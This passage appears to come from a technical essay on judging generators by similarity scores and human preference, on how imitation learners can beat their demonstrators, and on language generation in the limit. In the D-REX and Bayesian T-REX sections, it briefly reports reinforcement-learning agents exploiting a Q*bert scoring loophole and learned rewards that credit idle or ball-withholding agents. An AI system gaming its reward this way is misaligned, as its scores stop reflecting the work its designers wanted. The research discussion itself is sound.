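Researchers often judge image generators by how similar their images are to real ones overall, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. FID then compares the features of the real images, P, with those of the generated images, Q:

FID = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + trace(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_PΣ_Q)^½)

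Here μ is the average of each feature, Σ is the table of how the features vary together, and the trace is the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. A lower score is better. The formula uses only averages and pairwise variation, so two sets of images can get a perfect score of zero and still differ in other ways.

Han and colleagues give an example with two features, x and y. The real points form two round clusters, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the generated points form one elongated cloud halfway between them. Both sets have the same means and covariances, so the FID is zero. But x and y are unrelated within each real cluster, while they rise and fall together throughout the generated cloud.

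The FID can also miss violations of an exact rule. Suppose x follows a bell curve centred on zero, and y is x or −x with equal probability. In every real point, x and y then have the same absolute value. A generator that picks x and y independently from the same bell curve breaks this rule essentially every time. The real and generated points both have averages of zero, equal variances and no correlation, so the FID is again zero.

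Real features are more complicated, and breaking some rules does raise the FID. But in a graph drawing, moving one node can add several crossings while changing few pixels, and thickening every edge slightly can change the features without adding a crossing. A similarity score is more useful for catching the opposite failure, where a generator satisfies the criterion with outputs that look nothing like the examples.

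### Whether the criterion measures what people want

Such outputs exist. Van Wageningen and Mchedlidze (2025), in *Same Quality Metrics, Different Graph Drawings*, took good drawings of five graphs and gradually moved the nodes towards six target shapes, including a large X, a grid and a dinosaur. Their program tried 30,000 changes to each drawing and accepted only those that brought it closer to the target, apart from some random moves to avoid getting stuck. The program also required the chosen criterion to stay almost constant. For example, the number of crossings could change by at most 5%.

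They had expected crossings to be hard to preserve, because small movements often change which edges cross, but most of the graphs could take on the new shapes while preserving them. Stress was the hardest single criterion to keep constant while changing a graph's shape, and requiring both stress and crossings to stay constant prevented most of the distortion. A tree-like graph could take on almost any shape even with four criteria held constant, whereas a mesh could take on almost none.

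Unlike a generator that imitates good drawings, the search was designed to find bad ones. The experiment still shows that a low crossing count is weak evidence of a good drawing, and that reporting stress beside it makes the evidence stronger. Adding more criteria does not make the total a measure of taste. *How to Draw a Planar Graph* (2026) averages ten scores for drawings without crossings, and cautions that the average is "not intended as a model of human preference".

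People may not see the quality that a criterion measures. In *The Perception of Stress in Graph Drawings*, Mooney, Purchase and colleagues (2024) explained stress to 105 people recruited online and asked them which of two drawings of a graph had less of it. Eight experts did the same task. The newcomers could learn to see the difference, but not necessarily by comparing the distances that define stress. Even the experts found the task difficult. People, like generators, can apparently recognise a quality through something correlated with it.

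People also don't necessarily improve these scores when they draw graphs. Mooney and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants untangled large graphs on a wall display. The participants' drawings had no fewer crossings and no lower stress than those of a standard program.

In the largest set of human choices so far, people rarely picked the kind of drawing most common in SmartGD's low-crossing examples. ForceAtlas2 drew about two thirds of those examples, but on 1,000 test graphs, participants in Zhang and colleagues' study chose its drawings only 4.8% of the time. They chose Kamada–Kawai's 42.5% of the time and neato's 34.8%. A generator could therefore imitate the examples perfectly and still produce many drawings of a kind that people seldom pick.

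People may still care about crossings, since participants often said they liked a drawing because it had none. In SmartGD's test results, ForceAtlas2 produces about five fewer crossings per graph than Kamada–Kawai, but its stress is almost 50% higher, and people may not think the trade-off is worthwhile. Participants also chose only one favourite from eight, so we learn little about the other seven, which might have been nearly as good.

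Asking people is slow. Zhang and colleagues needed 172 hours of participants' time, so they tested whether AI models could make the choices instead. They trained a vision model on about 56,000 human choices. They also gave GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, one earlier human choice as a guide for each new graph. The vision model agreed with people 36.8% of the time and GPT-4o-mini did so 33.1% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 38.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models, especially vision models, could stand in for human judges.

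A control makes that conclusion look weaker. Their counts show how often each judge chose each program, so we can calculate how often two judges would agree if each kept the same overall preferences but ignored which graph they were shown.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Expected if choices ignored the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 38.3% | About 31% |
| Vision model | 36.8% | About 37% |
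| Language model | 33.1% | About 33% |
| Always choosing Kamada–Kawai | 42.5% | 42.5% |

People agree with one another more than their overall preferences would predict, so they must be responding partly to the individual graph. Neither model does this, and always choosing Kamada–Kawai would match people's choices more often than either model did. On the 45 test graphs where every participant chose the same drawing, the vision model picked it only 13 times and the language model 18 times.

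Some of the models' mistakes are harmless, because Kamada–Kawai and neato often produce almost the same drawing. When Zhang and colleagues counted very similar drawings as the same choice, the vision model's agreement with people rose to 50.7%, and agreement between people rose to 50.1%. They don't report how often always choosing Kamada–Kawai would match people's choices under this count, so it is hard to know how much of the model's agreement comes from judging the individual drawing. The vision model seems mainly to have learned which programs people like. A generator trained on its choices might learn only to imitate those programs, and the same model would still give it a good score.

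A generator that learns from people's choices therefore needs testing with people, preferably ones who took no part in the selection. They could compare two drawings of a new graph, one from the generator and one from the control, and choose which they prefer. If selection made no difference, each would win half the time. Suppose the generator wins 60% of these choices, and drawings that people had selected for the same graphs win 66% against the control. The generator has then closed (60 − 50) / (66 − 50), or about 63%, of the gap between the control and the selected drawings. The calculation uses 66% rather than 100% because tastes differ. In the earlier experiment with pairs of drawings, even the one with fewer crossings won only 65% of the time.

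## Whether an imitator can exceed its examples

A generator that imitates its examples perfectly closes 100% of the gap between the control and those examples. But some generators outperform everyone who supplied their examples, even though training rewards them only for resembling those examples. The short argument that this is impossible relies on assumptions that often fail.

### Why a perfect imitator is only average

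Suppose that k demonstrators supply the examples, and that each input goes to one of them at random. Let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that demonstrator i gives output y for input x. With unlimited examples and a network flexible enough to fit them exactly, likelihood training produces the average of the demonstrators' distributions:

f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Let R(f) be the average reward of a demonstrator or generator f, for example how often it gives the right answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the fact that averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards:

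R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

If three demonstrators are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the imitator is right 60% of the time. It can match the best demonstrator only if all of them are equally good.

The argument assumes that the generator samples from exactly the distribution it learned, and that the choice of demonstrator for an input doesn't depend on who would handle that input well. If either assumption fails, the generator may beat every demonstrator.

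### Taking the most probable output

Many generators have a sampling temperature τ, which changes the learned probabilities p(y) after training:

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

At temperature τ = 1, the generator samples from the distribution it learned. Lower temperatures favour the more probable outputs, and in the limit as τ approaches 0, the generator always gives the most probable one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe this as a vote among the demonstrators, which the most popular output wins.

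Suppose a chess position has one right move, and three demonstrators each play it 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, each plays a particular wrong move that the others don't. In the pooled examples, the right move has a 60% probability and each wrong move has about 13%, so at a temperature near 0 the imitator always plays the right move.

The vote isn't necessary here, because a generator trained on only one of these demonstrators would also assign the right move a higher probability than the mistake. It becomes necessary if each demonstrator plays the right move only 40% of the time. A low-temperature imitator of any one of them would then always make that person's mistake, but in the pooled data the right move is still the most common, at 40% against 20% for each mistake.

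If all three demonstrators prefer the same wrong move, pooling their games doesn't help, and a low temperature turns 40% success into none.

| Each demonstrator's play | Right at τ = 1 | Right at τ = 0.5 | Right as τ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, with a mistake of their own | 60% | 87% | 100% |
| Right 40% of the time, with a mistake of their own | 40% | 57% | 100% |
| Right 40% of the time, all with the same mistake | 40% | 31% | 0% |

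Over many positions, some votes are right and others are wrong. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a sufficiently low temperature beats the best demonstrator exactly when a model that always gives its most probable output does. Whether this happens depends on both how often the demonstrators err and how their errors differ. Similarly, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) combined the answers of several language models and found that each model's learned weight depended on how unrelated its errors were to those of the others, rather than on how well it did alone.

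Voting also requires outputs that several demonstrators might share. Chess players often choose the same move, but two graph-drawing programs will almost never put every node in the same place. SmartGD's generator returns a single drawing for each graph, so it has no sampling temperature to lower, and its success needs an explanation other than voting.

### Chess players rated up to 1000

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of temperature with ChessFormer, a 50-million-parameter network that predicts the next character in chess games written as text. They trained separate versions on games from the chess server Lichess, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the rules, the board positions or the players' ratings.

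Each network then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a standard chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached ratings of about 1500, although another part of the analysis puts the first at about 1450. Even a player rated 1450 would probably score about 93% against an opponent rated 1000. The third network did not exceed its limit of 1500.

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues took 100 games that the first network had played at the low temperature. At every turn they sampled 100 alternative moves at τ = 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Lowering the temperature raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to about 40%, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The network also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits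 the idea that weak players often play reasonable moves until they blunder, and that a vote removes many of the blunders.

They attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity in its examples. For positions that occurred often enough, they calculated

diversity = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂(number of legal moves)

where p(y) is the share of players who chose move y. The value is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. Average diversity was highest in the games of players rated up to 1000 and lowest in those of players rated up to 1500. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 with random errors added, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy 2000.

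That explanation is based on only three networks, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely recur. A limit on the network itself would produce much the same results. If a network this small, without the board position as input, can't get far beyond 1500, all three versions would stop at about that level whatever their examples contained.

Results from another chess program partly support this alternative. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine networks that learned to predict human moves, each from players in one rating band. The lowest band starts at 1100 and the highest at 1900. They report that every network plays above the band it learned from, and compare the lowest to "a committee of 1100-rated players". So games by players rated well above 1500 seem to contain enough varied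 errors for a vote to help. The comparison with ChessFormer is loose, because each Maia learned from a narrow band of players, while the third ChessFormer also learned from many players far below its limit.

Maia also shows that a vote would not remove some errors. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. In one position, Maia's predictions suggest that players keep choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500. An imitator of weaker players would learn the same mistake, and lowering the temperature would cause the imitator to make it more often.

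Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also lowered the temperature of several language models answering questions about short passages, and the answers improved. But they compared each model with itself at higher temperatures, so the test doesn't show whether any model beat the people whose writing it learned from.

### Keeping the best output for each input

Selection can make an example set better than every source it came from. Suppose program A leaves 10 crossings in one graph and 30 in another, and program B does the reverse. Each averages 20, but keeping the better drawing of each graph gives a set that averages 10. In general, if cᵢⱼ is the number of crossings that program j leaves in graph i, and there are m graphs,

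(1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ ≤ minⱼ (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢⱼ

The left side is the average for the selected set and the right side is the average for the best single program. They are equal only if one program draws every graph at least as well as all the others.

A perfect imitator of the selected set would average 10 crossings, half as many as either program but the same as its examples. This is how SmartGD's network could outperform each of the seven programs by imitating their best drawings, while the network that imitated only ForceAtlas2 did no better than ForceAtlas2.

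The generator still has to predict which kind of drawing suits a new graph, because no program will count the crossings for it. If it draws like either A or B but can't tell which would do better on a given graph, it will choose the worse one about half the time and average 20 crossings again. It keeps the gain from selection only to the extent that it can predict from the graph which drawing would have fewer crossings.

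Selection also works with a single source if its outputs vary. Language model developers often generate N answers to a question and keep the one with the highest reward. If one answer has probability F(s) of scoring no more than s, the best of N answers has probability F(s)^N of doing so. With seven answers, the best has a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of being in the source's top tenth.

Generating N answers each time takes a lot of computation, as *Faster WIND* (2024) notes, so developers may train the model to imitate the selected answers instead. *BOND* (2024) derives the exact distribution of the selected answers and trains the model to match it. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), one round of this makes a model only as good as picking the best of N from the original, and further improvement takes more rounds. With perfect imitation, two rounds of picking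 the best of seven would equal one round of picking the best of 49. More rounds make good answers more common, but they can't produce an answer that the original model could never have given. Like SmartGD's self-challenging, repeated selection is a form of explicit optimisation.

The inequality applies only if the selector and the final judge use the same criterion, and people who choose drawings by taste use different ones. In *Beauty in the Eye of AI*, participants chose the Kamada–Kawai drawing more often than they agreed with each other, so one person's favourites may suit someone else slightly less well than the Kamada–Kawai drawing of every graph would. Asking several people about each graph and keeping the most popular drawing would probably give a better set.

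### Specialists and combined knowledge

Demonstrators sometimes sort themselves by expertise. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so most examples about law come from people who know it, even if nobody selected the writers.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. If half of the questions come from each field, each expert is right 60% of the time. If they wrote equal numbers of examples in each field, a perfect imitator would be right 60% of the time too. But if each writes 80% of the examples in their own field, the imitator is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, without any change in temperature.

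Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection, although it needs no one to select outputs. They prove that an imitator of two demonstrators, a and b, can beat both only if

average of (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x)) > 0

where r_a(x) is demonstrator a's average reward on input x and g(a|x) is the share of the examples for x that come from a. Roughly, the demonstrator who writes more about a subject has to be the one who knows more about it. Meeting the condition isn't enough, however. A demonstrator who is better at everything and also writes more would satisfy it, but mixing in the other's work would still lower the average.

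The taxonomy has two other categories: skill denoising, which is the vote described above, and skill generalisation, in which a model combines knowledge from several demonstrators to answer a question that none of them could. Abreu and colleagues tested all three with a large network of facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts each knew some of the facts, had false beliefs about the rest, and wrote paragraphs for a language model to learn from. The model then had to complete sentences such as "The capital of X is".

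In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to that of a single expert. About 20 experts would give the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 would give many different wrong ones.

To test skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and varied how closely the experts stuck to what they knew. At the loosest setting, experts wrote down one in five of the facts they were certain to get wrong. With enough experts, the model answered almost every question correctly, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Voting may explain some of this, since the false beliefs again appear to have been random.

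Combining knowledge was much harder. One expert might know which company a person works for, and another might know the city where that company is based. Given the person, the model had to name the city directly. It had learned almost all the single facts and had trained on 80,000 two-step questions in which both facts came from the same expert. When the facts came from different experts, it answered only 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts based on which names and relations tend to occur together.

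Rewording the paragraphs about single facts raised the model's accuracy to 37%. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, which here was the name of the company. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing this step down turns the problem into two questions that individual experts could have answered.

Their taxonomy doesn't cover discovering skills that no demonstrator has. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also say that removing errors gives no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, suggests that a model might do so, for example by training on people's observations of the sky and finding cycles that the observers had missed. He considers several such possibilities plausible but finds the evidence unclear.

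### Learning from ranked examples

An imitator can't determine which drawing is best from a set of examples with 30, 20 and 10 crossings. If the set contains only the drawing with 10, the imitator has no reason to prefer one with 5, because it looks no more like the example than one with 15 does.

A ranking adds the missing information about which direction is better. A score that falls steadily as crossings increase fits the ranking and also places an unseen drawing with 5 crossings above all three ranked drawings. But a score that peaks at 10 crossings fits the ranking equally well, so going beyond the examples depends on the trend continuing. Ranking all seven of SmartGD's candidate drawings would also provide more information than picking the best, up to log₂ 5,040, or about 12.3, bits per graph compared with 2.8.

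T-REX, a method from 2019, learns a reward from ranked examples of behaviour, such as recorded video games. If the ranking puts example b above example a, that pair adds

−ln σ(R(b) − R(a))

to the loss, where R is the total learned reward over an example. This has the same form as SmartGD's discriminator loss, but T-REX compares good examples with better ones, whereas the discriminator only compares examples with generated drawings. Reinforcement learning then trains an agent to maximise the learned reward.

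Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, found a way to produce rankings without asking anyone. Their method, D-REX, works like this:

1. Train a network to imitate the demonstrations.
2. Let it act, but replace some of its actions with random ones, using several levels of noise.
3. Rank the runs with less noise above those with more.
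4. Learn a reward from the ranking, then train an agent to maximise it.

The ranking comes from the assumption that adding noise makes the behaviour worse. Features that become more common with noise are probably bad, and those that disappear are probably good. For graph drawing, one could take good drawings and move their nodes at random, by larger and larger amounts. The learned score would probably penalise crossings, but also every other change the noise causes, including departures from the style of the program that drew the examples.

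Brown, Goo and Niekum tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, using demonstrations from partly trained agents. It beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. These are four of the results:

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Imitation alone | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 94.7 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 187.7 | 187.7 | −115.9 | 972.9 |
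| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,013.8 | 22,543.8 |

The reported scores for D-REX are somewhat inflated, because Brown, Goo and Niekum trained each agent three times and reported the run with the best true score. In Q*bert, the agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Imitation alone also beat the best demonstration in that game, but its scores varied widely.

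They also proved when an imitator is guaranteed to outperform its demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most e at any step, and let γ be the discount factor, which makes each step's reward count slightly less than the one before. The guarantee holds if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible total reward by more than 2e/(1 − γ), plus an allowance for imperfect optimisation. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the total cannot exceed 100. An error of 0.1 per step then limits the guarantee to demonstrators who fall more than 20 short of the best possible total. Improvement is therefore easier to guarantee when the demonstrator is poor.

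Later work has questioned how widely these methods apply. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that more noise may not always mean worse behaviour in complex tasks, and that an agent maximising a fixed learned reward can reach situations the demonstrations never covered. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that beating an expert requires some additional signal, and that D-REX and similar methods also need an environment to practise in. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations as the signal, rather than a ranking, but acknowledges that this works only when seeking novelty happens to help with the task.

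When people supply the rankings, the method closely resembles a standard way to train language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) discusses T-REX alongside InstructGPT, a language model whose developers trained it with example answers, human rankings, a reward model and reinforcement learning.

A learned reward can still favour the wrong behaviour outside the ranked examples. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of T-REX that keeps many possible reward functions instead of one. Given 12 ranked demonstrations, it outscored the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested. In Breakout it averaged 391 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration.

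Brown, Coleman and colleagues then evaluated an agent that never released the ball in Breakout. It scored no points, but the learned rewards predicted a score of 41.2 for it, about three times what they predicted for an agent that actually scored 41. In the game Beam Rider, better players survived longer, and an agent that did nothing got a high predicted score because it lasted until the emulator timed out. The researchers corrected the Breakout prediction by adding two runs to the ranking, a strong one at the top and the one that never released the ball at the bottom. The predicted score for never releasing the ball fell to −5.

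## Producing correct outputs without identifying the rule

T-REX and D-REX infer a reward and then look for behaviour that scores well under it. A generator doesn't always need to infer the rule, because it only has to produce an output that satisfies it. It can sometimes do this even when no number of examples would be enough to identify the true rule.

### Why examples rarely settle the rule

Mark Gold (1967) introduced the standard model of this problem, a game between a learner and an adversary, and Dana Angluin (1980) worked out exactly when the learner can succeed. Both players have a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages. A language here is any set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences or all crossing-free drawings of a graph written out as coordinates.

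The adversary secretly picks a language K from the list and shows only strings from K, one at a time. It may show them in any order and repeat them, but it must eventually show every string in K. After each example, the learner guesses which language on the list is K, and nobody tells it whether the guess was right. The learner *identifies K in the limit* if all its guesses are right from some point on.

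With two candidates this is easy. Suppose K is either the set of all strings or the set of strings with an even length. The learner guesses "even length" until an odd-length string appears, then switches permanently to "all strings". It ends up right in both cases, though it can never be certain of "even length", because an odd-length string might still appear.

With an infinite list of candidates, the same uncertainty can make success impossible. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) explains why with sets of integers. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for every integer a, the set of integers from a upwards. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and above". If the learner never guesses this, the adversary keeps counting, K is "0 and above", and the learner has failed. If the learner does guess it, the adversary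 shows −1 and continues counting up until the learner guesses "−1 and above", then shows −2, and so on. Either the learner fails at some stage by never guessing that stage's set, or the adversary eventually shows every integer. In the second case, K is the set of all integers, and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

Angluin's condition describes the lists of candidates that avoid this problem. Each candidate must have a finite group of members that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. The set of all integers has no such group if the list also includes every set of the form "a and above", because any finite group of integers fits into one of those sets. If the candidates are all sets of multiples, the number 4 alone is such a group for the multiples of 4. Few interesting lists meet the condition. Gold had already shown that identification fails for the regular languages,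 which are those a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

### Generating valid strings anyway

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the learner's task in the same game. After each example, the learner must output a string that the adversary hasn't shown yet, and it succeeds if all its outputs belong to K from some point on. Every candidate has to be infinite, or the learner could run out of new strings. They proved that a single algorithm succeeds on every countable list of candidates, meaning any list we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

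The task is trivial for the integers. The generator outputs a number larger than any example so far, which belongs to K whichever candidate K is. It does this without ever determining whether K has a smallest member.

This strategy relies on strings that belong to every candidate still consistent with the examples, but sometimes there are no new ones. Suppose each candidate is an arithmetic progression, such as 5, 8, 11 and so on, plus a finite number of arbitrary extras. All the examples so far could be extras, so no other number is guaranteed to belong to K. A generator can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers shown so far, i and j, with j the larger, and outputting j + (j − i). After the adversary has shown all the extras, the two largest numbers will eventually both come from the progression, and every output from then on will belong to it. Some early outputs may be wrong,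 and the generator can't determine when the errors have stopped.

The general algorithm has to work without knowing anything about the structure of the list. Trusting each candidate until an example contradicts it, then moving to the next, fails if a candidate that contains all of K comes before K, since no member of K will ever contradict it. Suppose the list starts with the multiples of 3, 2, 4, 8 and 5, in that order, and K is the multiples of 4. The algorithm would reach the multiples of 2 and stay there. If it output the smallest multiple of 2 not yet shown, it would output 2 every time, which is not in K.

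Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does this at step t:

1. Take the first t candidates and drop any that lack one of the examples.
2. Call a remaining candidate *critical* if it is a subset of every remaining candidate that comes before it.
3. Output the smallest unseen member of the last critical candidate.

Here is the algorithm on the same list:

| Step | New example | Remaining candidates (multiples of) | Last critical candidate | Output |
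|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 3 | Multiples of 3 | 3, wrong |
| 2 | 48 | 3, 2 | Multiples of 3 | 3, wrong |
| 3 | 16 | 2, 4 | Multiples of 4 | 4, right |
| 4 | 40 | 2, 4, 8 | Multiples of 8 | 8, right |
| 5 | 12 | 2, 4 | Multiples of 4 | 4, right |

At step 4 the generator has the wrong set, the multiples of 8, when K is the multiples of 4. Its output is still right, because every multiple of 8 is also a multiple of 4.

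If a candidate listed before K lacks some member of K, the adversary must eventually show that member, which rules the candidate out. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so after some step every remaining earlier candidate contains K, and K is critical from then on. Each critical candidate is a subset of the critical ones before it, so the last one is K or a subset of K, and anything the generator takes from it is valid.

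There may be no program that can check whether one infinite set contains another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore also give a version of their algorithm that only checks whether a given string belongs to a given candidate set. It uses these checks to compare longer and longer initial stretches of the sets.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved a stronger result for finite lists of candidate languages. After a fixed number of examples, which depends only on the list, the generator can produce new valid strings forever. Identification has no such guarantee, even with two candidates. If one language contains all strings and the other contains only those of even length, the adversary can delay the first odd-length string for as long as it likes. A generator can still output even-length strings from the start, because they are valid in both languages.

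### What is lost by covering the whole set

The algorithm keeps its outputs valid by choosing them from smaller sets. At step 4 it chooses from only half of the valid numbers, and on other lists the set can keep shrinking. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), in some cases the algorithm produces infinitely many valid strings that still make up a zero share of K.

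Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that whenever identification is impossible, a generator that writes one token at a time, as language models do, cannot avoid errors and still be able to produce every unseen member of K. If such a generator existed, we could identify K by testing which strings it can produce, comparing the results with each candidate on more and more strings, and naming the first candidate that agreed. Eventually that candidate would always be K.

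*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), by the same three researchers, removes the restriction on the type of generator. It also studies a weaker goal, in which the generator may miss a finite number of members. Suppose K is either all the positive integers or all of them except one. No learner can identify K, because a number that hasn't appeared yet might still appear later. But a generator that can output any number above the largest one shown will eventually make no errors, and at each step it misses only finitely many members.

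The allowance helps only when the candidates are this similar. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer a, the set of integers from a upwards. A generator that has been shown nothing below −10 must be able to output almost every integer below −10 in case K is all the integers, but must avoid those integers in case K starts at −10. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the allowance is also not enough for the regular languages. They also prove that it doesn't help a generator that must eventually stop changing its set of possible outputs. The generator for the positive integers never stops changing its set, because the largest number shown keeps growing.

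Examples of invalid strings would remove the difficulty. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a generator with both valid and invalid examples can achieve full coverage for any countable list. Each wrong candidate, even one that contains K, eventually conflicts with an example, so the generator can succeed by going through the list in order.

Later theorems require the generator to output only a share of K instead of nearly all of it. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, put the members of K in a fixed order and measure the fraction of the first n that the generator ever outputs. The *lower density* is the lowest level to which this fraction keeps returning as n grows. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) recounts that their first guarantee, from 2025, was a lower density of 1/8. They have since raised it to 1/2 for every countable list,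 which is the best possible. Strings the adversary has already shown don't count toward the generator's fraction, so even if the generator knew K, an adversary that took turns with it could show about half of K's strings first.

Half of K is far more than Kalavasis and colleagues' results might suggest, but a generator can reach that density and still leave long gaps. Suppose it outputs every other member of K, except that it skips 10 in a row after the thousandth, 20 after the millionth, 30 after the billionth and so on. Its lower density is still 1/2, because the gaps are a vanishing share of the total, but their length grows without limit.

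Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure coverage in every sufficiently large stretch. On this stricter measure, the best achievable share depends on the list and can be anything from 0 to 1/2. One generator can achieve the best share for every candidate at once if the strings lie along a line. In two or more dimensions, as when a language model represents text as vectors, doing as well as possible for one candidate can mean doing worse for another, and someone then has to decide which candidates matter most.

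A graph-drawing program needs only one good drawing per graph, so missing half of K hardly matters, but an image generator that left out whole subjects would be less useful.

### One correct answer per question

In Gold's game, K is a single set, but many generators have to respond to an input. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that each have many correct answers, such as a math problem whose solution can be written in a huge number of ways. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question, then has to give one correct answer to each new question from the same source.

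Generalizing from the training questions to new ones requires an assumption. One option is to assume a simple demonstrator, whose way of choosing answers is on a known, fairly short list. Another is to assume a simple reward, meaning that the rule for which answers are correct is on such a list, while the demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way. If the examples are solutions written by students, the first option involves modelling how those particular students write, and the second involves modelling what makes a solution correct.

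Joshi and colleagues argue that assuming a simple reward is much less demanding when the demonstrator is always correct. Suppose a rule allows five correct answers to each of ten questions, and each demonstrator settles on one or more of the correct answers to each question and uses those equally often. There are 31 possible choices per question, so 31¹⁰, or about 820 trillion, different demonstrators are possible for this one rule.

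If every answer to every question is correct, a generator gets full reward without any training, but it may still be unable to match the demonstrator. Suppose there are 2,000 equally likely questions with two possible answers each, and the demonstrator has arbitrarily picked one answer to each. After 1,000 examples, the generator has seen at most half of the questions. On the rest, it can do no better than give each answer a probability of 1/2, which puts it at a total variation distance of 1/2 from the demonstrator. The average distance over all questions is therefore at least 1/4. More examples would help with these 2,000 questions, but for any number of examples, a larger set of questions causes the same problem.

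The score is perfect here even though the distributions are far apart, so closeness between the distributions, which the earlier distance bounds rely on, is sufficient for a good score but not necessary.

### How maximum likelihood can choose the wrong rule

If the demonstrator is on the list, maximum likelihood works well, and Joshi and colleagues give a guarantee similar to the one Rittler and Chaudhuri proved for valid outputs. If only the reward is simple, maximum likelihood can fail badly. Joshi and colleagues show this with an example that has one question and two possible rules.

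Suppose rule A accepts 100 answers and rule B accepts 101, and the only answer that both accept is y\*. Rule B is the true one, and the demonstrator always answers y\*. The generator can choose evenly among the answers that A accepts or evenly among those that B accepts. Each example has probability 1/100 under A and 1/101 under B, so maximum likelihood picks A, and more examples only increase A's likelihood advantage. The generator then gives a correct answer 1% of the time.

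A generator that could repeat y\* would have been right every time, so the failure comes from a mismatch between the generator's options and the demonstrator's behaviour. A more flexible generator can fit every demonstration and still answer new questions wrongly. Suppose one rule accepts only the answer 0, another accepts both 0 and 1, and every demonstration is 0. A generator that answers 0 to every question it has seen and 1 to every new question has the highest possible likelihood on the demonstrations, but its new answers are all wrong if the first rule is the intended one. Similarly, a generator that memorises its training drawings can have a perfect training loss and still draw new graphs badly.

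### A learner that hedges between rules

Joshi and colleagues' own learner gives every candidate rule a weight, which starts at 1. For each training question, it does the following:

1. It chooses the answer for which the rules that accept it have the greatest total weight.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer and drops every rule that rejects it.
3. It doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the answer the learner chose.

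With rules A and B, y\* has a total weight of 2 and every other answer has a weight of 1, so the learner answers y\* from the beginning.

The learner doubles the weight of the remaining rules that its answer failed to satisfy, in case one of them is true, even though it never finds out whether its answer was wrong. Suppose there are six rules of weight 1. Three accept only answer a, one accepts both a and b, and two accept only b. The learner chooses a because the rules that accept a have a total weight of 4, against 3 for b. If the demonstrator then answers b, the learner removes the three rules that accept only a and doubles the weight of the two that accept only b. The rule that accepts both keeps its weight, so the total falls from 6 to 5.

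The total can never rise. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrator's, so the rules that double weigh no more than those that disappear. The true rule never disappears, because the demonstrations are correct, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the initial total, the number of rules |R|. So

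M ≤ log₂ |R|

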